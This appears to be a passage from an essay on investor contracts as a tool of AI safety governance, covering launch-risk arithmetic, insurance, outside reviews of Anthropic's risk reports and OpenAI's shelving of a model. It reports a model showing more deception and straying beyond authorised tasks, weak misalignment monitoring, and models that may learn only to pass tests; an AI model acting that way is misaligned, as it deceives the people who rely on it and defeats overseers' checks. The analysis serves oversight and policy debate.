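Suppose an investor owns 1% of a developer. If the developer launches now, there is a 2% chance of a serious accident that would make the shares worthless. Otherwise, the developer will be worth $150 billion. If it finishes its tests first, it will be worth $140 billion for certain. The investor's stake is worth $1.4 billion if the developer waits and $1.47 billion on average if it launches now. Launching now gives the stake's value a standard deviation of $0.21 billion, so the investor prefers to wait only if λ, the weight it puts on the standard deviation, is above a third (0.07 divided by 0.21). Moreira Tomei and colleagues think λ is low during periods of excitement about AI,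 which would favour the early launch.

Suppose the accident would also cost the public $500 billion. The investor's calculation stays the same, because E(X) counts only the investor's own returns. But if the developer had to insure the public against the accident, a fair premium would be $10 billion (2% of $500 billion), and the investor's share would be $100 million. Launching early would then be worth only about $1.37 billion to the investor, so even an investor who didn't mind risk would want the tests.

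The main attraction of governing AI through markets is that it can give companies a financial reason to be careful without waiting for a regulator to write detailed rules. Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that insurance, auditing, customers' purchasing standards and investors' own research can all do this. When insurers raised premiums for commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, for example, some owners fitted new roofs to get a better price. An AI developer might accept outside tests to lower its own premiums.

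No insurer could easily cover a loss of $500 billion. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest that insurers might pass some of the risk to bond investors, who would lose their money if a specified disaster happened. They acknowledge that AI systems are hard to inspect, that many companies rely on the same few models, so one failure could affect them all at once, and that courts have not settled who is liable, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

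Investors already bear some losses. Uncertainty about AI's risks discourages large companies from buying it, and some suppliers have promised customers unlimited compensation to keep their sales up. Those promises move customers' losses to the suppliers' shareholders. Lawsuits could be expensive, and a government might ban a model after a serious accident. Fines are a weak threat by comparison. California's maximum fine for violating a framework is $1 million, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

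These losses give investors a good reason to care about accidents that customers notice or that a court could trace to the company. They give investors much less reason to care when the harm is hard to trace, for instance because an attacker used several companies' models. The losses also stop growing once the company has failed, so the shareholders of a developer worth $150 billion may lose the same amount whether an accident costs the public $200 billion or $5 trillion.

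### Whether safety terms would last

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argues that pressure for profit erodes the structures companies set up for safety. If he is right, a board committee might start out independent and gradually lose that independence as the company raised money, hired people who hoped to sell their shares, and found reasons to make exceptions.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute about Anthropic's conduct. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed actions by the company that worried him, including $500 billion of computing deals and the end of its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological misuse, the delay of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.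 He defended ending the pause commitment as necessary flexibility and argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

Amodei's list is decent evidence that a company can give up revenue for safety and still attract investors. But Anthropic was growing extremely fast, so its investors had little reason to complain. His argument about the frontier also makes erosion of the company's mission hard to detect, because almost anything that makes the company bigger can count as helping that mission.

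A protective provision would slow this erosion, since the company could not weaken the committee without the investor's consent. But the investor also pushes the company for profit, and might consent in return for cheaper shares. Requiring the consent of a party with no financial stake as well, such as Anthropic's trust, would be safer.

### What outsiders can check

An investor also has to know whether the company is keeping its promises. The best evidence on how hard this is to check comes from METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR has since examined Anthropic especially closely.

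Anthropic publishes risk reports with some material removed. In a review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the August report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers had Anthropic's internal version of the report but little other access. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think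 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An investor who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Anthropic could have blocked or cut that October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it made no redactions. In November it made many to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with clear instructions about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic redacted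 most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related gap between the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, eight days before it priced its shares, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

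Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. That is a fair reason to keep them from investors, some of whom compete with Anthropic or own shares in its competitors, but not from directors, who owe the company loyalty. An investor could therefore ask that the committee receive every outside review in full. For its own information, it could ask that reviewers have the right, as METR already does, to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether their conclusions depended on the redacted material.

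Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that such reviews restrain a company at all. In September Amodei had promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR is too small, that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives the evaluators. A contract with investors could fix only the last of these problems, by guaranteeing the evaluators' access for several years. Someone at the company also has to want the review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that Anthropic's trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

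A further obstacle is that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Training may teach a model only to do well on the tests. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that safety standards do not have to rest on judgments outsiders cannot examine.

If Cotra is right, an investor should not make its $400 million depend on the model passing a safety review, because a pass might mean little and the reviewer would be under enormous pressure to give one. The contract could instead require the company to commission a review and the directors to discuss it before a launch. Anyone with access to the board's minutes could confirm that both happened.

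### A release that OpenAI gave up

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

There is no public evidence that investors asked for this decision or objected to it. The safety committee's role is not public either. So at least one developer has given up a major release without known pressure from investors, which weakens the case that investors need to impose terms.

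This was a fairly easy case, however, because OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and business customers might have abandoned it. OpenAI also went only about six weeks longer than planned without a new flagship, because it released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The model in the earlier example would be a harder test, because customers would like it and might never notice that it was unusually good at helping with dangerous laboratory work.

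OpenAI could also afford to wait. A smaller developer with little cash and an investor's payment to collect at launch might not have been able to, and the fifth term would help such a developer most. OpenAI's full funding contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any investor's payment depended on the October release.
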